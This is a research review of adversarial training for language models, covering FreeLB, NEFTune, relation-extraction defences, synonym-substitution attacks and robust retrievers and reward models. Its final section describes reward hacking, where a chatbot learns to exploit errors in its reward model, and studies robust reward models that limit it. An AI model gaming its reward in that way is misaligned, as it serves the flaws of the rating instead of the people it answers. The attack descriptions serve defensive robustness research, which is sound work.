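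Adversarial perturbations clearly beat random ones for LSTMs on film reviews, so the direction of the perturbation mattered there. The evidence that it matters for pretrained transformers on GLUE is weaker. FreeLB with $K=1$ would train on random noise alone, making it an ideal control, but Zhu and colleagues did not report it. The available comparisons suggest that random noise gives most of the accuracy gain with much less computation.

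### Noise in instruction tuning

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, used random noise to train models that generate text. They worked on instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of requests and good answers. At every training step, their method draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each number in the embeddings and multiplies it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

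Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the number of values per token. This scaling comes from FreeLB and gives the noise a Euclidean norm of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$ for a text of any length. With $\alpha = 5$, 100 tokens and 4,096 values per token, each value changes by at most 0.008. Training uses no attack and no added penalty, so it takes the same compute as before.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 preferred LLaMA's answer 29.8% of the time after ordinary training on the Alpaca dataset, and 64.7% of the time after training with noise. This gain of about 35 points was an exception, as gains on three other datasets were between 7.5 and 9.3 points.

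Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change, so the noise apparently affected how the model answered more than its knowledge. Its answers also became longer, and people and judge models tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues argued that length alone could not explain the gains. They found that the model trained with noise fit its training answers less closely and repeated less of their exact wording, but had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. This is good evidence of less overfitting, but it doesn't show how much of the 35-point gain came from better answers rather than longer ones.

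Training only a small set of added parameters on top of a compressed model produced smaller gains. On Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.7% to 31.4% with the best noise level and to 28.6% with another.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these methods, mostly to fine-tune small models or as a baseline for new methods. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on logical reasoning. The team trained one version of its smaller model with FreeLB and another with a less compute-intensive penalty on changes in the prediction. Both scored 57.53. The team dropped FreeLB for its larger model because of the training time. The two versions also differed in another part of the training loss, but the result agrees with the earlier findings on R3F.

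*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses FreeLB as a baseline, with three steps and the original budgets, and *RanAT4BIE* (2025) discusses FreeLB and SMART in work on biomedical information extraction. Because adversarial perturbations take a lot of computation to generate, *IM-BERT* (2025) instead changes BERT's architecture to make it more stable and fine-tunes it only on unaltered text.

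Researchers also train newer language models with random noise. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) adds noise while training an 8-billion-parameter model to find companies, dates and amounts of money in financial text. The dataset has only 1,693 sentences, and in the GLUE tests perturbations helped most on small datasets.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) also concerns fine-tuning on small datasets. In one version of its method, a large language model writes several noisy rewrites of each training example that keep its meaning. The model being trained processes all of them and learns from the one with the highest loss. As in other adversarial training, the model trains on the worst case, but the method chooses that case from real texts instead of searching for it with gradients. These texts can differ from the original in structure as well as wording.

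None of these papers reports using adversarial embedding perturbations to pretrain a leading general-purpose model. The perturbations are still used to raise accuracy, mainly in specialized fine-tuning, where the alternatives include random noise and penalties that require less computation.

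## How is adversarial training adapted to relation extraction?

Relation extraction is the task of finding which relation a text states between two named entities. In "Miettinen hired for WPS champ Sky Blue", the entities are a person and a football club, and the relation is employment. A classifier takes the sentence with both entities marked and picks from a fixed list of relations, which usually includes "no relation". The results can fill a database, such as one of protein interactions reported in medical papers.

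Many pairs of entities have no listed relation, so a classifier that always answers "no relation" can have high accuracy. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted relations that are correct) and recall (the share of actual relations that the classifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

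With a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%, F1 is 68.6%.

### Labels from a database

Labelling sentences by hand is slow. Distant supervision, which Mintz and colleagues proposed in 2009, takes the labels from a database instead. If the database lists a relation between two entities, every sentence that mentions both gets that relation as its label. A standard dataset of this kind combines *New York Times* articles with Freebase, a large database of facts. Its training set has 522,611 sentences covering 281,270 pairs of entities.

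Many of these labels are wrong. Han, Liu and Sun (2018), in *Denoising Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction via Instance-Level Adversarial Training*, cite a sentence about American soldiers who drove jeeps onto an estate in Iwate after Japan's defeat. Iwate is in Japan, so the sentence gets the label "location contains", although it does not state that relation.

To limit the damage from mislabeled sentences, researchers group all sentences about the same entity pair and train on the group's label. One common method uses attention to give less weight to sentences that seem uninformative. Grouping works only if at least one sentence in the group states the relation, which is often doubtful because the *New York Times* dataset averages fewer than two sentences per pair.

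Wu, Bamman and Russell (2017), in *Adversarial Training for Relation Extraction*, applied adversarial training to grouped sentences of this kind, where a pair of entities can have several relations at once. They tested convolutional and recurrent networks on two datasets and reported that the training was generally effective for both and significantly improved the precision of the predicted relations. Later papers differ on what Wu, Bamman and Russell perturbed. Han and colleagues describe it as the vector for a whole sentence, while a 2020 paper on biomedical text describes it as the word embeddings.

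### Filters that are also called adversarial

Han and colleagues also use the name adversarial training for a method that trains two components against each other to find correctly labeled sentences, without perturbing anything. First, an ordinary classifier divides the training data into a small set of sentences with high-confidence labels and a large set with doubtful ones. A discriminator then learns to score the high-confidence sentences high and the doubtful sentences low, while a sampler learns to pick the doubtful sentences that the discriminator scores highest.

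If $P(s)$ is the sampler's probability of picking sentence $s$ and $D(s)$ is the discriminator's score for it, the sampler minimizes

$$-\sum_{s} P(s)\,\log D(s)$$

Suppose two doubtful sentences have scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Picking each half the time gives a loss of 1.20, and picking the first 90% of the time lowers it to 0.33. Every ten passes through the data, the method moves sentences that score highly on both components into the confident set. *DSGAN*, by Qin, Xu and Wang (2018), likewise trains a generator against a discriminator to identify correctly labelled sentences.

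Han and colleagues compared their filter with Wu and colleagues' perturbations and with attention alone. The table shows precision, in percent, on the *New York Times* data at three levels of recall.

| Network | Method | 10% recall | 20% recall | 30% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Attention | 69.4 | 60.6 | 51.6 |
| Convolutional | Perturbations | 71.7 | 58.9 | 51.1 |
| Convolutional | Sampler and discriminator | 80.3 | 70.2 | 60.3 |
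| Recurrent | Attention | 66.8 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Recurrent | Perturbations | 72.8 | 64.6 | 55.3 |
| Recurrent | Sampler and discriminator | 79.1 | 67.3 | 54.1 |

The test set has 1,950 known facts, so 10% recall means finding 195 of them. To reach that recall, the recurrent network made about 97 wrong predictions with attention and about 73 with perturbations, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' claim about precision. For the convolutional network, however, perturbations helped only at the lowest recall. The test also counts true facts missing from Freebase as wrong, so all these precision figures are probably too low.

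Filtering beat perturbations in five of the six comparisons, probably because a perturbation doesn't correct a wrong label. If the Iwate sentence is wrongly labeled "location contains", adversarial training trains the model to give nearby inputs the same wrong label.

### Perturbations on hand-labelled data

Human-labeled datasets give a clearer test of whether perturbed embeddings help. In *Adversarial training for multi-context joint entity and relation extraction*, Bekoulis, Deleu and colleagues (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM to find entities and their relations at the same time. They perturbed the embeddings with one gradient step on the sum of the two tasks' losses, so a single perturbation attacks both tasks. They then trained the model on both the original and the perturbed embeddings.

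The perturbation budget is $\alpha\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of values in an embedding. With 100 values and $\alpha = 0.01$, the budget is 0.1. The value of $\alpha$ was chosen from between 0.0001 and 0.05 because larger perturbations consistently lowered the scores in early tests.

*Adversarial Learning for Supervised and Semi-supervised Relation Extraction in Biomedical Literature* (Su and Vijay-Shanker, 2020) used the same one-step attack on a convolutional network. Two of its three datasets cover which proteins interact, and the third covers where in a cell a protein is found. The table gives both papers' F1 scores for relations on unaltered text.

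| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE04, news | 47.14 | 47.45 | 0.31 |
| CoNLL04, news | 61.04 | 61.95 | 0.91 |
| DREC, Dutch property advertisements | 52.26 | 53.12 | 0.86 |
| ADE, drug side effects | 74.58 | 75.52 | 0.94 |
| AIMed, protein interactions | 75.6 | 76.9 | 1.3 |
| BioInfer, protein interactions | 86.4 | 87.1 | 0.7 |
| LocText, protein locations | 78.8 | 79.5 | 0.7 |

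Neither paper reports the spread between runs, so any one of these gains could be chance. But if adversarial training made no difference, all seven results would be gains only one time in 128. The cause of the gains is less certain, because neither paper reports a run with random noise, which gave much of the same benefit when researchers fine-tuned transformers on GLUE.

Bekoulis and colleagues wrote that adversarial training improved both tasks, but it did not in every setting. When they gave the model the entity boundaries in CoNLL04, F1 for relations rose from 67.01 to 67.99, while F1 for entity types fell from 93.26 to 93.04.

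Su and Vijay-Shanker also tried training on several perturbed copies of each sentence. They computed one adversarial perturbation $r$ and made further copies by adding much smaller random vectors $e_i$ to it:

$$L(x,y) + \sum_{i} L(x + r + e_i,\,y), \qquad e_0 = 0$$

A second copy raised F1 from 76.9 to 77.4 on AIMed, from 87.1 to 87.3 on BioInfer and from 79.5 to 79.8 on LocText. A third copy lowered the scores to about where they had been with one. Su and Vijay-Shanker suggested that extra copies cover more points near the original sentence. A simpler possible explanation is that the second copy roughly doubles the weight of the adversarial loss, because the two copies are nearly identical and the formula adds their losses. Doubling that weight with a single copy would have distinguished between the two explanations, but they did not report this.

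The network also received grammatical information about each word, such as its part of speech. Perturbing both this information and the word embeddings gave slightly lower scores than perturbing the word embeddings alone.

Virtual adversarial training, which doesn't need labels, was less reliable. Su and Vijay-Shanker added as many unlabelled sentences as there were labelled ones. F1 rose slightly on AIMed and LocText but fell from 86.4 to 84.1 on BioInfer, where recall dropped by 8 points. When they instead used the labelled sentences without their labels, F1 on BioInfer was 86.8. The added unlabelled sentences probably differed too much from those in BioInfer. Using two or three times as many unlabelled sentences made the results worse.

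### Attacks on entity names

These papers tested only unaltered text. Li, Hogan and Shang (2024), in *READ*, attacked relation classifiers, then designed a training method based on the results. Their main target was FineCL, a pretrained transformer with additional training on relations. They used 1,000 test sentences from each of three datasets.

TextFooler, which replaces the most important words with near-synonyms, lowered FineCL's accuracy from 96.1% to 8.5% on Wiki80, a dataset with 80 relations, and from 90.1% to 27.6% on ReTACRED. In a sentence about Miettinen, replacing "Sky Blue" with "Jeez Blue" was enough to change the predicted relation from employment to none.

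Replacing a name in this way is usually a fairer attack than replacing an adjective in a film review, because the sentence still states that somebody hired Miettinen. But TextFooler can also replace a word such as "hired", and Li and colleagues don't report having human readers check the altered sentences, so some of the apparent errors may be correct predictions.

Next, they counted how often the attack changed words in the entities:

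| Dataset | Entity words as a share of the sentence (%) | Entity words as a share of changed words (%) | Attacks that changed an entity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 12.0 | 38.0 | 77.1 |
| ReTACRED | 9.2 | 12.7 | 52.6 |
| Wiki80 | 17.4 | 36.4 | 90.7 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies too much on entities. The evidence is good on SemEval and Wiki80 but weak on ReTACRED. TextFooler does not change very common words such as "the", and most of those are outside the entities. If such words made up 40% of a ReTACRED sentence, entity words would be about 15% of the words the attack could change, which is more than their 12.7% share of the words it did change.

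Relying on the entities is also sometimes reasonable. Many entities in SemEval are ordinary nouns, such as "kangaroo" and "legs", and these words are good evidence that the legs are part of the kangaroo.

### How READ trains on entities and context

READ makes two changes to token-aware adversarial training, which stores a perturbation for every token in the vocabulary and adds another for the whole sentence.

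The first adaptation is to store perturbations separately for tokens in entities and tokens in the context (the rest of the sentence). The token "blue" then has one stored perturbation for names such as "Sky Blue" and another for phrases such as "a blue car".

The second change is to leave some of the context unperturbed. For each batch, READ picks 10% of the context tokens at random on SemEval, or 15% on the other two datasets, and keeps their original embeddings throughout the attack. Li and colleagues did this to leave more of the sentence's perturbation budget for the entities and to let the model learn from clean context.

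Leaving a few context tokens clean should only slightly increase the perturbation to each remaining token. In a 25-token sentence with four entity tokens, a budget of 1 spread evenly moves each token by $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. If three of the 21 context tokens stay clean, each remaining token moves by $1/\sqrt{22} \approx 0.213$, about 7% more. Any benefit is therefore more likely to come from the clean context, although Li and colleagues did not test the two reasons separately.

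### What READ protects against

The table shows FineCL's accuracy in percent after four kinds of training. Like the training, the PGD attack uses gradients, and the other three attacks edit the text.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary | FreeLB | Token-aware | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTACRED | None | 90.1 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| ReTACRED | PGD | 56.4 | 64.2 | 68.6 | 76.2 |
| ReTACRED | TextBugger | 31.7 | 29.8 | 28.9 | 34.0 |
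| ReTACRED | BAE | 41.4 | 40.1 | 41.8 | 49.6 |
| ReTACRED | TextFooler | 27.6 | 28.6 | 30.0 | 38.9 |
| Wiki80 | None | 96.1 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Wiki80 | PGD | 58.7 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Wiki80 | TextBugger | 26.3 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 28.8 |
| Wiki80 | BAE | 37.8 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 40.0 |
| Wiki80 | TextFooler | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 |

READ raised accuracy under PGD by about 20 points on ReTACRED and 18 on Wiki80. Under TextFooler, it raised accuracy by 11 points on ReTACRED but 2 on Wiki80. The Wiki80 gain is 22 sentences in 1,000, not much more than the margin of error for a single result of this size. With READ, the classifier still mislabeled almost 90% of the Wiki80 sentences under TextFooler.

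Li and colleagues wrote that READ consistently outperformed the other training methods, but token-aware training did slightly better against TextBugger on Wiki80. They also report two accuracies for the ordinarily trained model on SemEval under TextFooler, 18.1% in one table and 15.9% in another. READ's accuracy in that test was 18.8%, so the gain is either 0.7 or 2.9 points.

READ's two changes were removed one at a time on SemEval. Without separate stores for entities and context, accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 18.8%. Without the clean context tokens, it fell to 16.3%, about the same as the 16.5% from token-aware training. The separate stores therefore did nothing for robustness in this test. The whole gain, about 25 more sentences classified correctly, came from leaving some context tokens unperturbed.

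READ also did little to change which words the attack targeted. On Wiki80, entity words made up 36.4% of TextFooler's changes after ordinary training and 35.4% after READ. The success rate of changes to entities fell from 84.2% to 80.0%. The model trained with READ still seems to rely on names nearly as much as the one trained ordinarily.

On unaltered text, READ helped most when there was little training data. F1 rose from 50.8 to 53.2 with 1% of the SemEval training set, and from 88.6 to 89.2 with all of it. Other ways to vary the training sentences worked about as well on SemEval. For example, training on sentences altered by BERT-Attack, which replaces real words, gave an F1 of 53.1 with 1% of the data. But it slightly lowered F1 on ReTACRED, from 62.8 to 62.7 with 1% of the data and from 83.2 to 82.7 with 10%. Li and colleagues did not report how well the model trained on these altered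 sentences resisted attacks.

### Tests with replaced names

Researchers can test a classifier's reliance on names more directly by replacing each name with another of the same type, such as one company with another. He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, built a benchmark called DREB this way. They trained a small network to predict the relation from the two names alone, then chose replacement names from which this network was least able to predict it. From the resulting sentences, they kept the ones that GPT-2 scored as most natural.

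LUKE, a transformer with special pretraining on entities, scored an F1 of 88.92 on the original Re-TACRED sentences and 39.40 on the altered ones. On TACRED, an earlier version of the dataset, its F1 fell from 70.82 to 44.40.

In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller drop for LUKE on TACRED, from 71.1 to 63.8. They also replaced names with others of the same type, but did not pick the least informative ones. The two tests differ in other details, but the choice of names probably explains much of the gap.

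Mensah and colleagues found that the drop also varied by domain. RoBERTa-large's score fell from 70.8 to 61.5 on TACRED and from 57.7 to 47.9 on biomedical text, but only from 75.1 to 72.7 on financial text.

During training, He and colleagues replaced names with random names of the same type from the training set and penalized any difference between the model's predictions for the two versions. Virtual adversarial training uses the same idea, but with a perturbation found by gradients instead of real names. Together with a second change to the loss, the name swaps raised LUKE's F1 on the altered Re-TACRED sentences from 39.40 to 77.71, while F1 on the original sentences fell by about one point. Without the swaps, F1 on the altered sentences was 39.72, so the swaps account for nearly all of the improvement.

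A penalty on prediction changes caused by dropout, which doesn't target names specifically, raised the score only to 40.89. Making predictions more consistent in general was therefore not enough. He and colleagues did not test FreeLB or READ, so their results don't show whether adversarial perturbations of the embeddings would have done better.

Mensah and colleagues mixed random noise into the entity embeddings, replacing each embedding $x$ with $0.5x + 0.5z$, where $z$ is a random vector. A small network sets the mean and spread of $z$ for each entity, and a penalty limits how much information $z$ can carry about the entity's name. This raised RoBERTa-large's F1 from 61.5 to 67.2 on TACRED with the entity names replaced, and left its F1 on the original names almost unchanged at 70.7.

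Hiding names completely can lower performance. When Mensah and colleagues replaced them with generic markers, LUKE's F1 on the original TACRED test fell from 71.1 to 63.6. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) explains why names can matter. For example, interpreting "Idaho businesswoman" requires knowing that Idaho is a place. A good classifier should use this kind of knowledge without predicting a relation just because the same two names appeared together in training.

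All these classifiers are fine-tuned BERT-type transformers. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested five open language models of up to 8 billion parameters without further training. Each question contained a sentence and three possible relations, two of which were opposites, such as "child" and "father". They then replaced the names with invented ones (Niels Bohr became Devin Rodriguez) or with XXX and YYY.

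When the questions included descriptions of the relations, the average score on sentences from FewRel, a dataset based on Wikidata, fell from 46.7 to 43.0 with invented names and to 42.6 with XXX and YYY. On a second dataset, TekGen, the corresponding scores were 55.9, 55.0 and 54.1, and the differences were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

These drops are far smaller than LUKE's on DREB, but the tests are too different to compare directly. The answer key is also questionable. In one printed example, it gives "child" as the relation from Aage to his father, Bohr, but the question defines "child" as the subject having the object as a child, which would make Bohr the child of Aage. Efeoglu and Paschke caution that their results do not show that the models had memorized the original names. The software that replaced the names may also have changed the meaning of some sentences,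 particularly for relations such as "mother" and "father" that depend on a person's sex.

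## Does embedding-space training protect classifiers against altered text?

Adversarial training on embeddings usually covers only a small region around each word's embedding. An attacker who replaces "dull" with "slow" may move the input outside that region, where the training did not constrain the prediction.

Embedding-space training could still help protect a classifier against altered text if the classifier's predictions stay smooth beyond the region the training covered, but READ's gains against text attacks on relation classifiers were uneven. Researchers have tried to improve this protection with larger perturbations, perturbations aimed at synonyms, and training on real altered texts.

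### Larger perturbations

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, removed the budget from FreeLB and let the attack take more steps. In their version, FreeLB++, every step has the same length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha$$

The number of steps therefore limits the perturbation's length, as a budget would. With a random start of length 0.087 and steps of 0.03, as in Zhu and colleagues' settings for RTE, the perturbation can reach a length of at most 0.18 in three steps and 0.99 in 30.

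Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, then attacked 1,000 test texts from each. The attacker could try 50 replacements per word and change up to 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review. The table gives accuracy in percent for five kinds of training. "Altered texts" means adding the output of a text attack to the training data. The last row shows a method based on synonyms.

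| Training | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| Altered texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| Synonym regions | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |

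FreeLB++ never uses altered text in training, so its gains carry over from embeddings to words. The gains are large except against BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB++ did no better than plain FreeLB. Clean accuracy rose slightly.

In a separate test on AG News, Li and colleagues changed only FreeLB's budget. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy under BERT-Attack stayed about the same (43.6% and 42.5%) and clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.9%.

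A budget of 1 gave exactly the same results as no budget, so the perturbations in that test were evidently never longer than 1. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 44 words of an average news item, moves each word by only 0.15. The attack probably still didn't reach a synonym at most positions, which suggests that much of the protection came from smoother predictions outside the training region.

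Accuracy under attack rose with the number of steps, peaked at 30, and then fell, perhaps because the perturbed embeddings no longer resembled the original text. Training with 30 steps also takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Regions built from synonyms

A ball around a word's embedding that is large enough to include the farthest synonym may also include unrelated words and antonyms. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, used the convex hull of the synonyms instead, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Every point in it is a weighted average:

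$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

The $v_j$ are the embeddings of the original word and its permitted substitutes. The attack takes ten gradient steps to find the weights that most change the classifier's prediction. A softmax produces the weights, as in Guo and colleagues' distribution search.

Suppose the original word is at (0.1, 0.4) and its substitutes are at (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9). Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (0.26, 0.44), which matches none of the three words. To push the attack towards a real substitution, Dong and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of the weights, which is 1.03 in this example and 0 when a single word has all the weight. The penalty raised a convolutional classifier's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

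They trained LSTM classifiers on IMDB and attacked them on 1,000 reviews. For comparison, they also trained classifiers with HotFlip-style word swaps, with perturbations inside a ball, and with perturbations inside a box around the synonyms. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | Genetic search | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
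| Box around synonyms | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| HotFlip-style swaps | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Convex hull | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

The comparison with the ball is less informative than it looks. Dong and colleagues normalized the embeddings as Miyato and colleagues had, and tried radii of 0.1 to 1 around each word. Miyato and colleagues' embeddings typically had a norm of about 16, so even the largest ball probably contained no synonyms.

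Training the LSTM took about two hours on one graphics card. The method reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews much more for BERT than for the LSTM. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, which almost tripled its errors, while its accuracy under the genetic search attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%.

The training and the attacks also used the same list of substitutes, which Alzantot and colleagues had built for their genetic search, but a real attacker can use any list. In Li and colleagues' AG News test, the defence's accuracy under TextFooler was 39.0% when it trained with the attacker's list and 28.2% when it trained with a different one, so the gain over ordinary training fell from about 20 points to 9. Some of that loss may be due to the quality of the second list, which came from GloVe vectors, where some antonyms lie close together.

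Much of the protection seems to come from the word vectors themselves. Dong and colleagues put their trained vectors into a new LSTM, froze them and trained the rest normally. Under genetic search, this LSTM was 73.4% accurate, compared with 7.9% for one with frozen GloVe vectors. On clean text it was less accurate than the GloVe model, at 84.1% compared with 88.5%. By their account, each update in their method adjusts the vectors of all of a word's substitutes together, while training in a ball adjusts only the vector of the word in the text.

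### Training on real altered texts

Training on altered texts avoids the gap between embeddings and words, but producing the texts is slow. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces an attack called A2T, which took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. A2T ranks all the words with one gradient calculation instead of deleting them one at a time, and it checks sentence similarity with a smaller model.

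Before each pass through the training data, Yoo and Qi attacked enough texts to produce altered versions equal to 20% of the dataset, then trained on the originals and the altered versions together. Attacking more of the data did not make the classifier more robust.

The table shows attack success rates in percent against BERT after ordinary training and after training with A2T. PSO, like PWWS, takes its substitute words from a dictionary.

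| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, used in training | 42.9 → 12.7 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

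Protection against the training attack was good on every dataset, but it carried over well to most other attacks only on IMDB. Assuming the IMDB attacks covered only reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 14% to 32%. On SNLI and the short film reviews, TextFooler still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though it chooses substitutes using the same kind of synonym vectors as A2T. Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets and fell by 0.1 points on SNLI.

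Yoo and Qi also collected 1,000 TextFooler examples from IMDB that had fooled the ordinary BERT. The BERT trained with A2T classified 94.0% of them correctly, but when TextFooler attacked this BERT directly, it succeeded on 66.0% of reviews. As with AdvGLUE, testing on examples made to fool another model makes the defence look much stronger than it is.

The quality of the altered texts matters too. When Yoo and Qi chose replacement words with BERT instead of synonym vectors, clean accuracy fell on all four datasets, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. They suggested that many of the new words had changed the meaning, so the classifier was learning from texts with wrong labels.

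### Embeddings and text under one protocol

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared training in embedding space with training on text, using the same datasets and four attacks. It also tested back-translation, which paraphrases each training text by translating it into another language and back, without searching for paraphrases that fool the model. The table shows the results for BERT on IMDB.

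| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler success (%) | Average success of four attacks (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 80.6 | 63.8 | 79 |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.8 | 94.7 | 66.2 | 158 |
| A2T texts | 92.6 | 86.5 | 59.5 | 1,601 |
| BERT-Attack texts | 92.6 | 72.8 | 52.6 | 1,495 |
| Back-translation | 93.4 | 45.9 | 41.6 | 211 |

Training BERT with PGD perturbations to its embeddings gave the best clean accuracy but made the model easier to fool with TextFooler. It lowered the success rates of two other attacks, A2T from 59.5% to 43.0% and BAE from 68.8% to 61.0%. Altinisik and colleagues concluded that robustness requires training on text.

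This is the opposite of Li and colleagues' result on IMDB, where models trained with FreeLB++ kept more than twice as much accuracy under TextFooler as models trained on altered texts. The size of the perturbations probably explains most of the disagreement. Altinisik and colleagues limited them to a length of 0.003, at least 50 times smaller than the limit Zhu and colleagues used on most GLUE tasks. In Li and colleagues' test on AG News, PGD with a limit of 0.01 left 21.8% accuracy under TextFooler, hardly more than ordinary training, while a limit of 0.1 left 43.6%. The negative result therefore applies to very small perturbations and doesn't rule out a benefit from larger ones.

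Altinisik and colleagues also wrote that training on adversarial texts gave better robustness than non-adversarial augmentation. Their IMDB results show the reverse. Back-translation, which is non-adversarial, had the lowest average attack success rate and took about an eighth of A2T's training time. On short film reviews, back-translation and the best adversarial texts were about equal (56.5% and 56.1%).

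In this study, A2T raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6% to 86.5%, whereas Yoo and Qi found that it lowered the rate from 85.0% to 66.0%. A difference of a few points between two defences is therefore little evidence that one is better.

### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Newer work covers models that score text instead of labeling it. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked all three. They counted an attack as successful if, for example, an edited irrelevant passage ranked first, or an edited bad answer scored higher than a good one.

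This makes success easy to check without asking people to read every text. The test is imperfect because hundreds of edits can also change a passage's topic. In one example, word swaps turned an irrelevant passage about trees into garbled text about coffee before it ranked first for a question about caffeine.

Tamber and colleagues trained the models in five ways: with random typing and word errors, with HotFlip token swaps, with one PGD step on the embeddings, with inserted text, and with paraphrases. For the errors, the swaps and inserted sentences, they added a penalty of the form

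$$\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

where $s(x)$ is the score of the original and $s(x')$ the score of the altered text. If the alteration raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty. Their combined method uses everything except paraphrasing, which gave little protection.

The attacks were much more thorough than those in the earlier studies. The search tested 256 variants at each step, for up to 512 steps. The table shows success rates in percent against a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B, with the average number of edits in brackets. Failed attempts count as 512 edits.

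| Training | Typing and word errors | HotFlip swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| Inserted text | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

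PGD training made the attacker's work harder, but less so than training on swapped tokens or even training on inserted text, which included no swaps. Against swaps suggested by a language model, every defence failed almost every time, and the combined method only raised the number of edits from 49 to 83.

Protection against inserted text depended more on the training method and the type of model. The combined method cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.32% for rerankers and from 31.2% to 10.4% for retrievers. With PGD alone, the rates were 20.1% and 28.2%. Stronger PGD training made retrievers more resistant to inserted sentences, but not reward models.

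PGD was better at improving ordinary performance. It gave retrievers the highest average search score of any method (58.1, versus 57.0 for ordinary training) and raised rerankers' score from 61.5 to 62.2. Tamber and colleagues used a single step and chose its size mainly by the loss on unaltered text, so a larger perturbation might have given more protection.

They then used the reward models to train chatbots. In this training, a language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly, but it may also learn to exploit errors in the ratings, which is called reward hacking. A robust reward model should have fewer errors to exploit.

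Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one set with an ordinary reward model and others with robust reward models, which were trained by the combined method. Gemini 3 Flash compared the chatbots' responses to 1,774 prompts. Under the weaker of two limits on how far a chatbot could drift from its starting point, Gemini picked the chatbot trained with the medium-strength robust reward model 46.3% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 42.6%. Under the stronger limit, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also tended to drift less.

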